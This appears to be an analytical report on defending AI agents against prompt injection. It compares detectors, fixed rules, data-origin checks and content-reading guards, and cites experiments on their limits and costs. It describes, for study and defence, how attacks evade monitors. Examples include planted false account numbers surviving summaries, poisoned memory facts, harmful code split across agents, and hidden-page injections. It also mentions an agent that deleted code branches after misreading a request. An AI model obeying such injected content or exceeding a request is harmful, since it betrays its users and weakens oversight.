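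Someone also has to write the rules and keep them up to date. Embrace The Red warns that developers of new features may forget to include OpenAI's link check, which was once missing from ChatGPT's macOS and iOS apps. An action that looks harmless can also have side effects that the rule's writer didn't consider. For example, Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email the user without approval. Willison describes an attack in which such an email, though sent only to the user, contained an image from an outside website. When the user opened the email, loading the image could send the attacker links to the user's private files.

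## Which threats require a monitor that reads content

A monitor has to read content when an attack looks like legitimate work on every other measurement and uses only actions that the rules permit. This is true of many fluent injections, misused tools, and some attacks that change a single argument. But reading it may not be enough, because the same words can be a legitimate request or an attack, depending on who wrote them and what the user wants.

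### A ceiling for every detector

How well a detector can work depends on how much its input differs between attacks and harmless cases. Let P(s) be the probability that an attack produces the signal value s, and Q(s) the probability that a harmless case does. The total variation distance between the two distributions is

TV = Σ max(0, P(s) − Q(s))

where the sum runs over all values of the signal. The distance is 0 if attacks and harmless cases produce every value equally often, and 1 if they never share a value.

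Suppose a signal scores each case low, medium or high. Attacks score low 30% of the time, medium 40% and high 30%. Harmless cases score low 40% of the time, medium 40% and high 20%. Only the high score is more common among attacks, by 10 percentage points, so the distance is 0.1.

For any detector that uses only this signal, recall R and the false-positive rate F satisfy

R − F ≤ TV

The proof is short. Suppose the detector flags the value s with probability φ(s), which lies between 0 and 1. Then R = Σ φ(s)P(s) and F = Σ φ(s)Q(s), so

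R − F = Σ φ(s)(P(s) − Q(s))

Dropping the negative terms and raising φ(s) to 1 in the remaining terms can only increase this sum, and the result equals the distance. *When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm* (Hu and Wang, 2026) uses this argument for monitors that check an agent's steps one at a time.

At a distance of 0.1 and a false-positive rate of 1%, recall is therefore at most 11%. If 2% of cases are attacks, at most about 18% of alerts are real attacks. The true figures can be far lower. In the three-value example, the best way to keep false positives at 1% is to flag one high score in 20 at random. This catches 1.5% of attacks, and about 3% of alerts are real.

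The total variation distance (TV) also limits AUROC. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) found that detectors of AI-written text can reach an AUROC of at most ½ + TV − TV²/2, which is 0.595 when TV is 0.1.

The distance between attacks and harmless messages can't be larger for a signal computed from the text than for the text itself, because the computation can only discard differences. If every attack named Ivan as the recipient and every harmless message named Anna, the distance between the texts would be 1, but the distance between their lengths might be 0. Reading the recipient's name would then identify every attack, even if length gave no information.

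Adding more meaning-blind measurements can also raise the limit on what a monitor can detect. In *Blind to What They Can Fix*, Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026) studied programs that AI agents had written along with checks to detect failures. When the environment changed, the checks missed at least half of the failures in four of five settings. Adding 32 randomly chosen statistics from the programs' own records removed most of the misses. However, no attacker was causing these failures or trying to keep the statistics normal.

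Observing more tool calls helps the detector for the same reason. If each of ten independent calls has a distance of 0.1, the distance for all ten together can reach 0.65. If a hijack takes only one call, the distance stays at 0.1.

Attackers can often make their attacks look more like harmless cases. On R-Judge, a benchmark of agent sessions, Hu and Wang found that a classifier using only the length of each session's record reached an AUROC of 0.940. Its performance fell to chance when the attacks had the same lengths as harmless sessions.

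### The same words from two senders

An agent should follow the instruction "Forward this invoice" when the user types it, but the same sentence on a web page may be an attack. A detector that receives only the sentence gets identical input in both cases, so it must flag both at the same rate, however well it interprets the sentence. To distinguish the two cases, it also needs information about who wrote the sentence and what the user wanted.

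*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) explains this with contextual integrity, Nissenbaum's theory of privacy. Whether sharing information is appropriate depends on who sends it, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is, and under what conditions it may be shared. Often, several of these can't be determined from the text alone.

Agents usually label each message as coming from the user or from a tool, and a gate that receives the label can tell the two invoice requests apart. The label doesn't separate a genuine supplier's email from a forged one, because both arrive through the mail tool. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, prove a version of this limit for software that derives an agent's permissions from text alone. The difference between how often such software accepts genuine records and how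 often it accepts forged ones can't exceed the statistical distance between the two kinds of record. If a forger copies the format and typical values of genuine records, and nothing else in the text distinguishes the forgeries, that distance is zero and the software can't accept genuine records more often than forged ones.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that even a perfect detector of untrusted text would not establish whether the requested operation is authorised. For example, a user may ask an agent to follow the instructions in an untrusted document.

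*Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik, 2026) tests how much the user's request and the surrounding text help a detector that removes suspicious sentences from tool outputs. The detector uses each sentence's embedding and the change in the embedding of the whole request and document when that sentence is removed. On AgentDyn, an agent using GPT-4o-mini completed 36.7% of harmless tasks with this detector. When the detector lacked the user's request, completion fell to 28.3%, and the success rate of fixed attacks rose from 3.5% to 7.9%. When it lacked the surrounding text, completion fell to 16.7%. The reduced versions stopped slightly more adaptive attacks, but only because they also removed more useful text. On the simpler AgentDojo tasks, all three versions performed about equally well.

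### Nine threats compared

The table shows what can separate each threat from legitimate activity. In the column for fixed rules, "yes" means that a rule can prevent the attack or its harmful result, even though it doesn't identify attacks. The last column assumes that the monitor also receives the user's request.

| Threat | Blind signal | Fixed rule | Data origin | Content reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
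| Garbled strings | Yes, such text is very improbable | Only limits the damage | Only limits the damage | Rarely needed |
| Hidden characters | Yes, they form patterns that are rare in ordinary text | Yes, software can remove them | Only limits the damage | Only if the monitor can decode them |
| Brute force | Often, because the volume is high | Yes, a cap limits the attempts | Only if it links the attempts | Helps little if each attempt looks harmless |
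| Theft to unknown destinations | Weakly, because many new destinations are harmless | Yes, it can block them | Yes, it can keep private data from outsiders | Rarely needed |
| Fluent injection | Rarely, because the wording is ordinary | Only if it forbids the resulting action | Often, because the instruction came from outside | Often, by comparing the action with the request |
| One changed argument | No, the calls look the same | Only if it excludes the new value | Yes, if the user gave the right value | Only if the request or a trusted record gives the right value |
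| False facts planted in memory | No, true and false statements look alike | Only by refusing whole sources | Partly, because true facts also come from outside | Only with independent evidence |
| Harmful goal split across turns | Rarely, because each step looks normal | Only if it blocks the final action | Partly, if the record survives every step | Only if the monitor can recognise the whole |
| Misuse of a permitted tool | Rarely, because normal work uses the same tool | Only limits the damage | Only if outside data caused the misuse | Often, if the request shows what the tool was for |

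Reading content adds least against the first four threats. Their distinguishing features are odd text, high volume or an unfamiliar destination, all of which a program can measure. An attacker can avoid these features by writing plainly, making few attempts and sending data somewhere the rules allow, and can still carry out the other five threats.

### A different account number

*The Devil is in the Context* (2026), a classification of prompt injections, has a separate category for attacks that change only the content of an agent's actions. The changed content can be plausible but wrong. *AIRGuard* (2026) gives the example of a valid email address that appears in a document but belongs to someone who should not receive the message.

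Fei and colleagues tested a banking agent whose user had told it where to send the rent. An attacker's notice then gave a different account number as plain data, with no instruction to the agent. When a conversation gets too long, many agents have a language model summarise the earlier part. Progent, which derives permissions from the user's request, treated this summary as if the user had written it. When the user later asked the agent to pay the rent, Progent allowed a payment to the attacker's account in 91% of cases with one method of generating permissions and 59% with another. It never allowed the payment when it used the user's own words instead of the summary.

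The models that wrote the summaries had read the whole conversation. They marked injected instructions as suspicious but rarely flagged the false account number. Unlike an instruction to an AI agent, an account number is normal in a payment notice.

Fei and colleagues fixed this by authenticating the user's messages on arrival and passing them to Progent word for word. In 40 attacked test runs with this fix, the attacker never completed an action. But the fix can protect a particular account number only if the user has stated it. If the user asks the agent to take the number from the notice, the gate still has to verify who sent the notice.

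### False facts in memory

Many agents store information for later sessions, so a single false statement can mislead them repeatedly. In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) planted plainly worded falsehoods in a benchmark that tests memory of long conversations. One stated that the user had 15 Spotify playlists when the correct number was 20. The false statements made up 1.2% of the stored text, but they cut the agent's accuracy from 85% to 30%.

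A content filter checked every statement before the system stored it. The filter caught 83.2% of indirect prompt injections in a separate test, but it rejected none of the 360 false statements. Its true detection rate for such statements could still be as high as about 1%. To reject the playlist claim, the filter would have needed data on how many playlists the user had.

Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, wrote 16 attack scenarios for an office assistant, each as both a planted instruction and a planted description. An instruction might tell the agent to copy an outsider on every email to a client, while a description might state that a colleague's address had changed. When asked to look for prompt injections, GPT-5.4-mini caught 85% of the instructions but only 6% of the descriptions, apparently because it reacted to authoritative language. DataFilter,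 a model trained to detect injections, caught none of either kind. With only 16 scenarios the percentages are rough, but the gap in GPT-5.4-mini's results is much too large to be chance.

A language model did better when it had more specific questions to answer. Torres and colleagues built a stricter check in which one language model scores factors including how a memory could change the agent's behaviour, how trustworthy its source is, and whether it contradicts other memories. A second model looks for signs that an injection manipulated the first. An average of about 15% of the planted descriptions got into memory with three of the four models tested, but 77% did with the small model Llama 3.1 8B. The check uses information about the source as well as content, so its success does not show that the text alone would have been enough. Torres and colleagues did not test the check against attackers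 who knew about it.

Trusting a memory according to its source can also make an agent miss correct answers. Karunanidhi tried ranking memories from outside sources lower when the agent searched for an answer. The original setting made no measurable difference. In a test where most outside content was harmless, a stronger setting raised accuracy from 32% to 70%. But when the correct answers came from outside sources, the agent no longer retrieved them, and accuracy fell to 4%.

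### Harmless wording and confident mistakes

Monitors can also miss planted instructions because the wording seems harmless. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) tested three released detectors that read content: ProtectAI v2 and two versions of Meta's Prompt Guard 2. Biswas set each detector's threshold on a standard collection of prompts and kept it fixed while varying the type of attack. The share of attacks missed ranged from 1% to 97%.

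The detectors scored the attacks they missed as almost certainly harmless, with averages between 0 and 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. A gate that sent only uncertain cases for closer review would therefore have passed nearly all of them.

Biswas then varied the wording of the instructions and, separately, whether they appeared alone or inside a document. The detectors responded mainly to harmful wording, not to the presence of an instruction in a document. Some of the missed instructions asked only for mild changes, such as translating the answer, but a request to forward a contract can be worded just as politely.

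More capable monitors should make fewer of these mistakes, but they take more computation. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proved that if time-lock puzzles exist, some specially constructed language models respond to harmful prompts that no filter much faster than the model can tell from harmless ones. A time-lock puzzle is one that takes a minimum amount of computing time to solve.

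### A goal split into harmless pieces

A content-reading monitor also needs access to enough of the attack. Hu and Wang studied attacks that divide a harmful program among several agents, so that each piece looks like part of an ordinary report. AgentDojo's bundled detector recognised crudely split attacks with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.84, but its AUROC fell to about 0.50 when the pieces resembled normal tool outputs. Joining the pieces end to end didn't help, but checking whether they could be grouped and ordered into one object separated attacks from non-attacks perfectly.

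A monitor that receives every piece may still miss an attack if it can't recognise what the pieces form. In another test, a monitor given all the pieces but not the type of encoding blocked none of 50 attacks, while one that was also given the type of encoding blocked all 50. An operator usually wouldn't have that information. When a language model was asked to reconstruct the program without it, the gate blocked only six.

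These experiments used three pieces of program code within one session, so they are only indirect evidence about a goal spread over a long conversation in ordinary language. Hu and Wang's method for recognising assembled code failed on a harmful instruction written in plain language, with an AUROC of 0.406. A monitor for attacks spread over a conversation would have to track what the conversation is leading to. The state-sponsored group that used Claude Code for espionage split its work in a similar way.

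Limiting which files and network connections the assembled program can reach would still prevent the theft, unless the agent legitimately needs to take the final step.

### Permitted tools

Sometimes even the full conversation is not enough to judge whether an agent should use a tool. OpenAI gives the example of a customer who tells a support agent that a refund never arrived. An honest customer and a dishonest one could send the same message, so a monitor that reads it would need the payment records to tell them apart. OpenAI compares detecting a well-developed prompt injection to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

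In other cases, the user's request does show whether an action is appropriate. If a user asks for a summary of a contract, the agent has no reason to email the contract to a colleague. The email tool may be permitted and the colleague may be an approved recipient, so rules that check only the tool and the recipient wouldn't stop the message. A monitor that compares the email with the request can recognise that the user didn't ask for it.

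This comparison matters even more when there is no attacker. In one case, an agent deleted remote code branches after misreading a vague request. A fixed rule could have prevented this only by blocking every such deletion or asking the user to approve each one. A monitor would have had to read the request to stop this deletion while allowing the ones users want.

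## How much safety the cheap layers add

A meaning-blind layer adds safety only if it stops attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Perplexity filters and similar detectors probably stop few such attacks once an agent has a well-trained model and a content-reading guard. Running the guard only when these detectors flag something can save computing time, but an attack they miss then never reaches the guard. Character checks, caps and fixed rules are more likely to add safety, because they can work when the guard fails.

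### Marginal safety

A layer's marginal safety is how much it reduces successful attacks when added to the existing defences. Suppose an attacker makes 1,000 attempts on an agent. The agent's model ignores 700 because of its training, and the guard stops 255 of the other 300, so 45 succeed. A new filter flags 200 of the 1,000 attempts. If the model and the guard already stop all 200, the filter adds nothing. If the 200 include all 45 successful attempts, the filter stops all the remaining attacks. If it flags successful attempts at the same rate as the rest, it stops nine.

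In general, if a share S of attacks succeeds now, and the new layer would stop a share c of those, then

marginal safety = c × S

In the example, S is 4.5% and the filter's recall is always 20%, but c can be anything from 0 to 1. A benchmark that measures recall on all attacks therefore isn't enough to determine c. The formula also shows that any further layer can add little when the model and the guard are both strong.

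### Two ways to connect a filter and a guard

An operator can let either layer block an input, so an attack has to get past both. Alternatively, the operator can run the guard only on inputs that the filter flags and send the rest straight to the agent.

Let R_g be the guard's recall, R_f the filter's recall, and B the share of attacks that both would catch. If either layer may block,

recall = R_g + R_f − B

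If the filter decides when the guard runs,

recall = B

B can't be larger than R_f, so the combined recall can't exceed the filter's.

Take a guard that misses 15% of attacks and a filter that misses 80%. The table shows the share of attacks that pass.

| What the filter catches | Either may block | Filter decides whether the guard runs |
|---|---|---|
| Only attacks the guard also catches | 15% | 80% |
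| Attacks independent of the guard's catches | 12% | 83% |
| Every attack the guard misses, and a few others | 0% | 95% |

The guard alone misses 15% of attacks, and a filter that catches only what the guard catches doesn't reduce that figure in either arrangement. A filter that catches what the guard misses is ideal if either can block, but it is the worst choice for deciding when the guard runs, because it would send the guard mostly attacks that the guard can't detect.

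False alarms combine in the same way. Suppose each layer has a 1% false-positive rate, one input in 1,000 is an attack, and the two layers make independent errors. In 100,000 inputs, the guard alone catches 85 of the 100 attacks and raises 999 false alarms. If the filter can also block inputs, it stops three more attacks and adds 989 false alarms.

If the filter decides when the guard runs, false alarms fall to about ten and the guard runs on about 1% of inputs, but the system catches only 17 attacks. A filter used this way needs a much lower threshold, so that it sends nearly all attacks to the guard, along with a lot of harmless text.

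### A test of a filter that decides when the guard runs

Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested this arrangement with their entropy detector, which adds up a model's uncertainty over the tokens of a prompt. As the guard, they used two versions of LLaMA Guard, a content-based classifier. The test stream had 17,297 prompts, including 724 attacks (4.2%).

| System | Precision | Recall | F1 | Guard calls saved |
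|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA Guard 1 alone | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.81 | none |
| LLaMA Guard 1 with entropy gate | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 42.2% |
| LLaMA Guard 2 alone | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.73 | none |
| LLaMA Guard 2 with entropy gate | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 33.8% |

Although the F1 scores are nearly equal, there was a small loss of safety. With the first version of the guard, lower recall let through roughly 20 more attacks. In return, false alarms fell from about 180 to about 140, and the system skipped 7,301 guard calls. At the measured 0.55 seconds per call, that saved a little over an hour of computing time on one high-end chip, or about three minutes for each additional missed attack. Whether that is a good trade depends on what the attacks could do.

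The reported savings are also a best case, because Alshaalan and Rodrigues chose the threshold that saved the most calls among those tied for the highest rounded F1. At the thresholds with the highest exact F1, the gate saved 22.3% of calls for the first guard and 16.7% for the second.

To keep recall this high, the gate had to send the guard about 58% of all prompts, including more than half of the harmless ones. That is acceptable only because a false alarm adds only one guard call.

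The test also favoured the filter, because every attack had the kind of optimised suffix it was designed to catch. The researchers chose the 4.2% attack rate to resemble the share of toxic and unsafe inputs in real chat logs, but most of those inputs don't contain optimised suffixes. If the gate treated handwritten attacks like harmless prompts, about 43% of them would skip the guard. A guard that catches 85% of the handwritten attacks it checks would then catch about 48% of the total.

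The entropy detector looked good beside perplexity because the harmless prompts had unusually high perplexity. Windowed perplexity saved 18.2% and 13.5% of guard calls with the two guards. Plain perplexity saved eight calls with one guard and 27 with the other.

### The model matters more than the filter

In their audit, Pratap and colleagues compared how much protection came from the model and how much from an added defence. They ran their 100 jailbreak prompts against the six models with no defence and with each of five defences. The perplexity filter flagged none of the prompts. The other defences included randomly changing characters, deleting the end of the prompt, and having a language model fill in masked words or rephrase the prompt.

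They also ran attacks that spread a harmful goal over four messages, while a monitor kept a running total of how harmful the conversation seemed. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

| Model | One message, no defence | One message, range across the five defences | Four messages, with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 | 0 | 0–1 | 5.0 |
| Gemma 4 | 0 | 0–5 | 21.0 |
| Qwen 3.6 | 0 | 0 | 34.9 |
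| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 | 0–11 | 75.7 |
| Phi-4 | 24 | 11–38 | 56.1 |
| Granite 4.1 | 56 | 28–62.5 | 59.9 |

Four of the six models refused all the single-message attacks without a defence, so no defence could improve on them. Averaged over the six models, attacks succeeded 13.3% of the time without a defence, and the best defence lowered this by 2.7 percentage points. With that defence, the success rate fell from 56% to 28% on Granite but rose from 24% to 36% on Phi-4. An operator using Granite would have stopped more of these attacks by switching to any of the four resistant models than by adding any of the defences.

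In 11 of the 30 combinations of model and defence, attacks succeeded more often than with no defence. Pratap and colleagues suggest that some defences weaken a model's refusals, for example by changing random characters so that a harmful request looks less like the ones the model learned to refuse. That may explain why this defence raised the attack success rate on Phi-4 from 24% to 38%. But some of the increases must be noise. The success rate on Gemma rose from 0% to 5% with the perplexity filter, even though a filter that can only block prompts can't make an attack work. Differences of a few percentage points between defences therefore mean little.

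The models' advantage didn't carry over to the longer attacks. DeepSeek-R1 went from refusing everything to complying in three quarters of conversations. The monitor, which scored the messages' content, flagged only 12% of the successful jailbreaks, compared with 15% of the conversations in which no jailbreak succeeded. The audit didn't run the four-message attacks without the monitor, so it can't show whether the monitor prevented anything.

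### Combined defences for Gemini

Shi and colleagues tested a model-level defence together with an added one. Google had trained Gemini 2.5 on examples of prompt injections and safe responses to them. The added defence was a warning not to reveal private information, placed after the untrusted text. The researchers used TAP, the strongest of their natural-language attack methods, to try to steal a passport number through a calendar entry.

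The best attack against each setup succeeded 94.6% of the time with training alone, 10.8% with the warning alone (on the older Gemini 2.0), and 6.2% with both.

The same layer can therefore look essential or minor depending on which defenses are already in place. Adding the warning to the trained model cut successful attacks by 88 percentage points. With the warning already in place, switching from the older model to the trained one cut them by less than five points. The two models also differ in other ways, so the smaller figure is only a rough estimate of the training's effect. The warning takes little compute, but it isn't meaning-blind, because it works only if the model understands it. It would also hinder a user who wanted the agent to pass on private details.

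Shi and colleagues didn't report a test of the trained model with a perplexity filter, but their other results suggest the filter would add very little. The training worked best against garbled text, the only kind the filter reliably catches. Between Gemini 2.0 and Gemini 2.5, the success rate of the best garbled attack fell from 74.8% to 4.2% in the email scenario and from 98.6% to zero in the calendar scenario. Natural-language attacks written with TAP still succeeded 53.6% of the time in the email scenario, and the filter had caught none of those in earlier tests. Even a filter that stopped every garbled email would remove only the 4.2%, and the attacker could use TAP instead.

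### What attackers use in practice

Filters for garbled text would be more useful if many real attacks were garbled, but nobody seems to have published data on how common such attacks are in the traffic of working agents. The available counts come from searches of public web pages, using methods that would miss garbled text.

Khodayari and colleagues confirmed 15,387 injections across their web archive and results from two search engines for internet-connected devices. About 99% were direct instructions to the model to drop its current task and do something else. But the researchers searched for known phrases, so they would have found a garbled string only if it came with one of those phrases. They considered using perplexity instead, but decided it would take too much computation for more than a billion pages. Calculating perplexity takes less computation than running a guard model but more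 than a text search.

Google searched the same archive and also found an overwhelming number of false matches in texts that discuss prompt injection. According to SecurityWeek, Google first searched for known patterns, then used Gemini and human reviewers to remove the false matches. Because Gemini and the reviewers examined only text that matched a pattern, the whole process can't have higher recall than the pattern list. The confirmed injections included pranks, attempts to keep AI agents away, search-engine manipulation and some malicious attacks.

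Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that Google's count of malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Neither Google nor the security company Forcepoint, which ran its own search, found evidence of sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. Attackers who copy a plain sentence don't need an optimiser, so garbled attacks are probably rare on the open web. They may be more common among attackers who target a particular model or guard and can test thousands of candidates.

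How much a filter adds to a guard depends on the share of attacks that are garbled. For a rough estimate, suppose the filter catches 75% of garbled attacks and no fluent ones, as in the Gemini email tests, and has a 1% false-positive rate. Suppose also that the guard misses 15% of both kinds, either layer can block an input, and one input in 1,000 is an attack. The filter then raises about 180 additional false alarms for each additional attack it stops if half of all attacks are garbled, and nearly 9,000 if 1% are.

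Another simple measure is for the browsing tool to pass only a page's visible text to the agent. About 70% of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found on the web were in parts of a page that a browser doesn't display, such as headers, comments and metadata. This filter would keep those injections from the agent, regardless of their content.

The gain in safety would still be modest, because most of these injections don't work. In 5,200 trials with 13 models, the models complied at most 8% of the time when they received a page as plain text, and at most about 1% when the page's structure was preserved. Few of the injections were meant to cause serious harm. Only 13 were meant to extract secrets or hidden instructions, while more than half were meant to disrupt the model's output.

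### Arguments for adding cheap layers

The most direct argument for cheap layers is that they save computation. Shi and colleagues note that a perplexity filter may need no extra computation, because the model can calculate the score while it processes the text anyway. But a filter saves many guard calls only if the guard skips the inputs that the filter passes. Otherwise, it saves only the calls for the few inputs it blocks. An operator can use a filter to save guard calls or to catch attacks that the guard misses, but the same filter can't do much of both.

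Defenders also hope that each layer will make attacks more expensive, even if it doesn't stop them. Shi and colleagues argue that combined defences force attackers towards methods that take more resources or are easier to detect. Their highly successful attack on the undefended Gemini 2.0 Flash cost less than $10.

A perplexity filter probably doesn't raise that price, because the garbled attacks it blocks were the more expensive kind. In the email scenario, finding the best garbled attack on the undefended model took 12,519 queries, while TAP needed 2,700. In the calendar scenario, the numbers were 125,188 and 4,320. An attacker who switched from garbled text to TAP because of the filter would save money. Other cheap layers can make attacks harder, such as a limit on attempts when new accounts are hard to get.

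The best argument for combining layers is that they may fail on different attacks. This is true of text that the guard can't read, because a character check can flag an encoded instruction without decoding it. It may also be true of attacks optimised to fool the guard. LLaMA Guard's recall in the gating test was lower partly because some suffixes had been optimised against it. Text that has to fool both a guard and a model may be odd enough for a filter to flag.

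The argument is weaker when the attack is a polite, fluent instruction inside an ordinary document. Perplexity filters and many guards both miss it, so the two layers fail together and the 12% estimate in the table above is too optimistic. A hard-coded check on where data may go can still stop data theft after both layers have failed.

### False alarms, upkeep and misplaced confidence

An added layer can also damage work without raising an alarm, for example by removing suspicious text. The University of Illinois' *The Hidden Cost of Prompt Injection Defense* (2026) measured this damage for defences built into language models. The tests placed an instruction inside material that the model had to translate, edit, count or search. The model should treat the instruction as part of the material. Obeying it means the attack has worked, but leaving it out of a translation is also an error.

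Across 48 configurations, models that obeyed fewer instructions usually dropped more of the text. Without a defence, Llama 3.3 70B preserved the relevant text in 96.5% of cases but resisted only 47.8% of the instructions. With the SecAlign defence, it preserved the text in 71.0% of cases and resisted 99.3% of the instructions. No configuration did very well on both measures, although further training recovered much of the lost text in one experiment. A gate that deletes flagged passages would have the same problem, and the deletion would count as a success in a test that counts only successful attacks.

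Each additional layer also needs upkeep, even if it stops almost nothing that the others miss. Alshaalan and Rodrigues recommend recalibrating their detector periodically and checking its false alarms in different languages and subject areas, which requires a fresh collection of harmless traffic. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) warns against testing detectors only on chat prompts, because retrieved documents and tool outputs may have quite different text statistics. A new tool or a different model may also require a new threshold.

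An operator who counts the attacks a layer blocks can also overestimate how much safety it adds. In the example with 1,000 attempts, a filter placed in front of the other defences would log 200 blocked attacks. If the filter's catches were independent of the other defences' catches, only nine of those 200 attacks would have succeeded without the filter.

Tests with fixed attacks can mislead in the same way. When Shi and colleagues reused 1,799 prompts with attacks built for Gemini 2.0, the success rate fell from 92% on that model to 18% on Gemini 2.5. New attacks optimised against Gemini 2.5 succeeded 94.6% of the time in the calendar scenario. Nasr and colleagues found in October 2025 that attackers can defeat most published defences by adapting to them.

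An operator can measure how much safety a new layer adds by testing the complete system with and without it, against an attacker who adapts to each version. The added safety is the difference between the attacker's two success rates. Running harmless tasks on both versions shows how much useful work the layer prevents.
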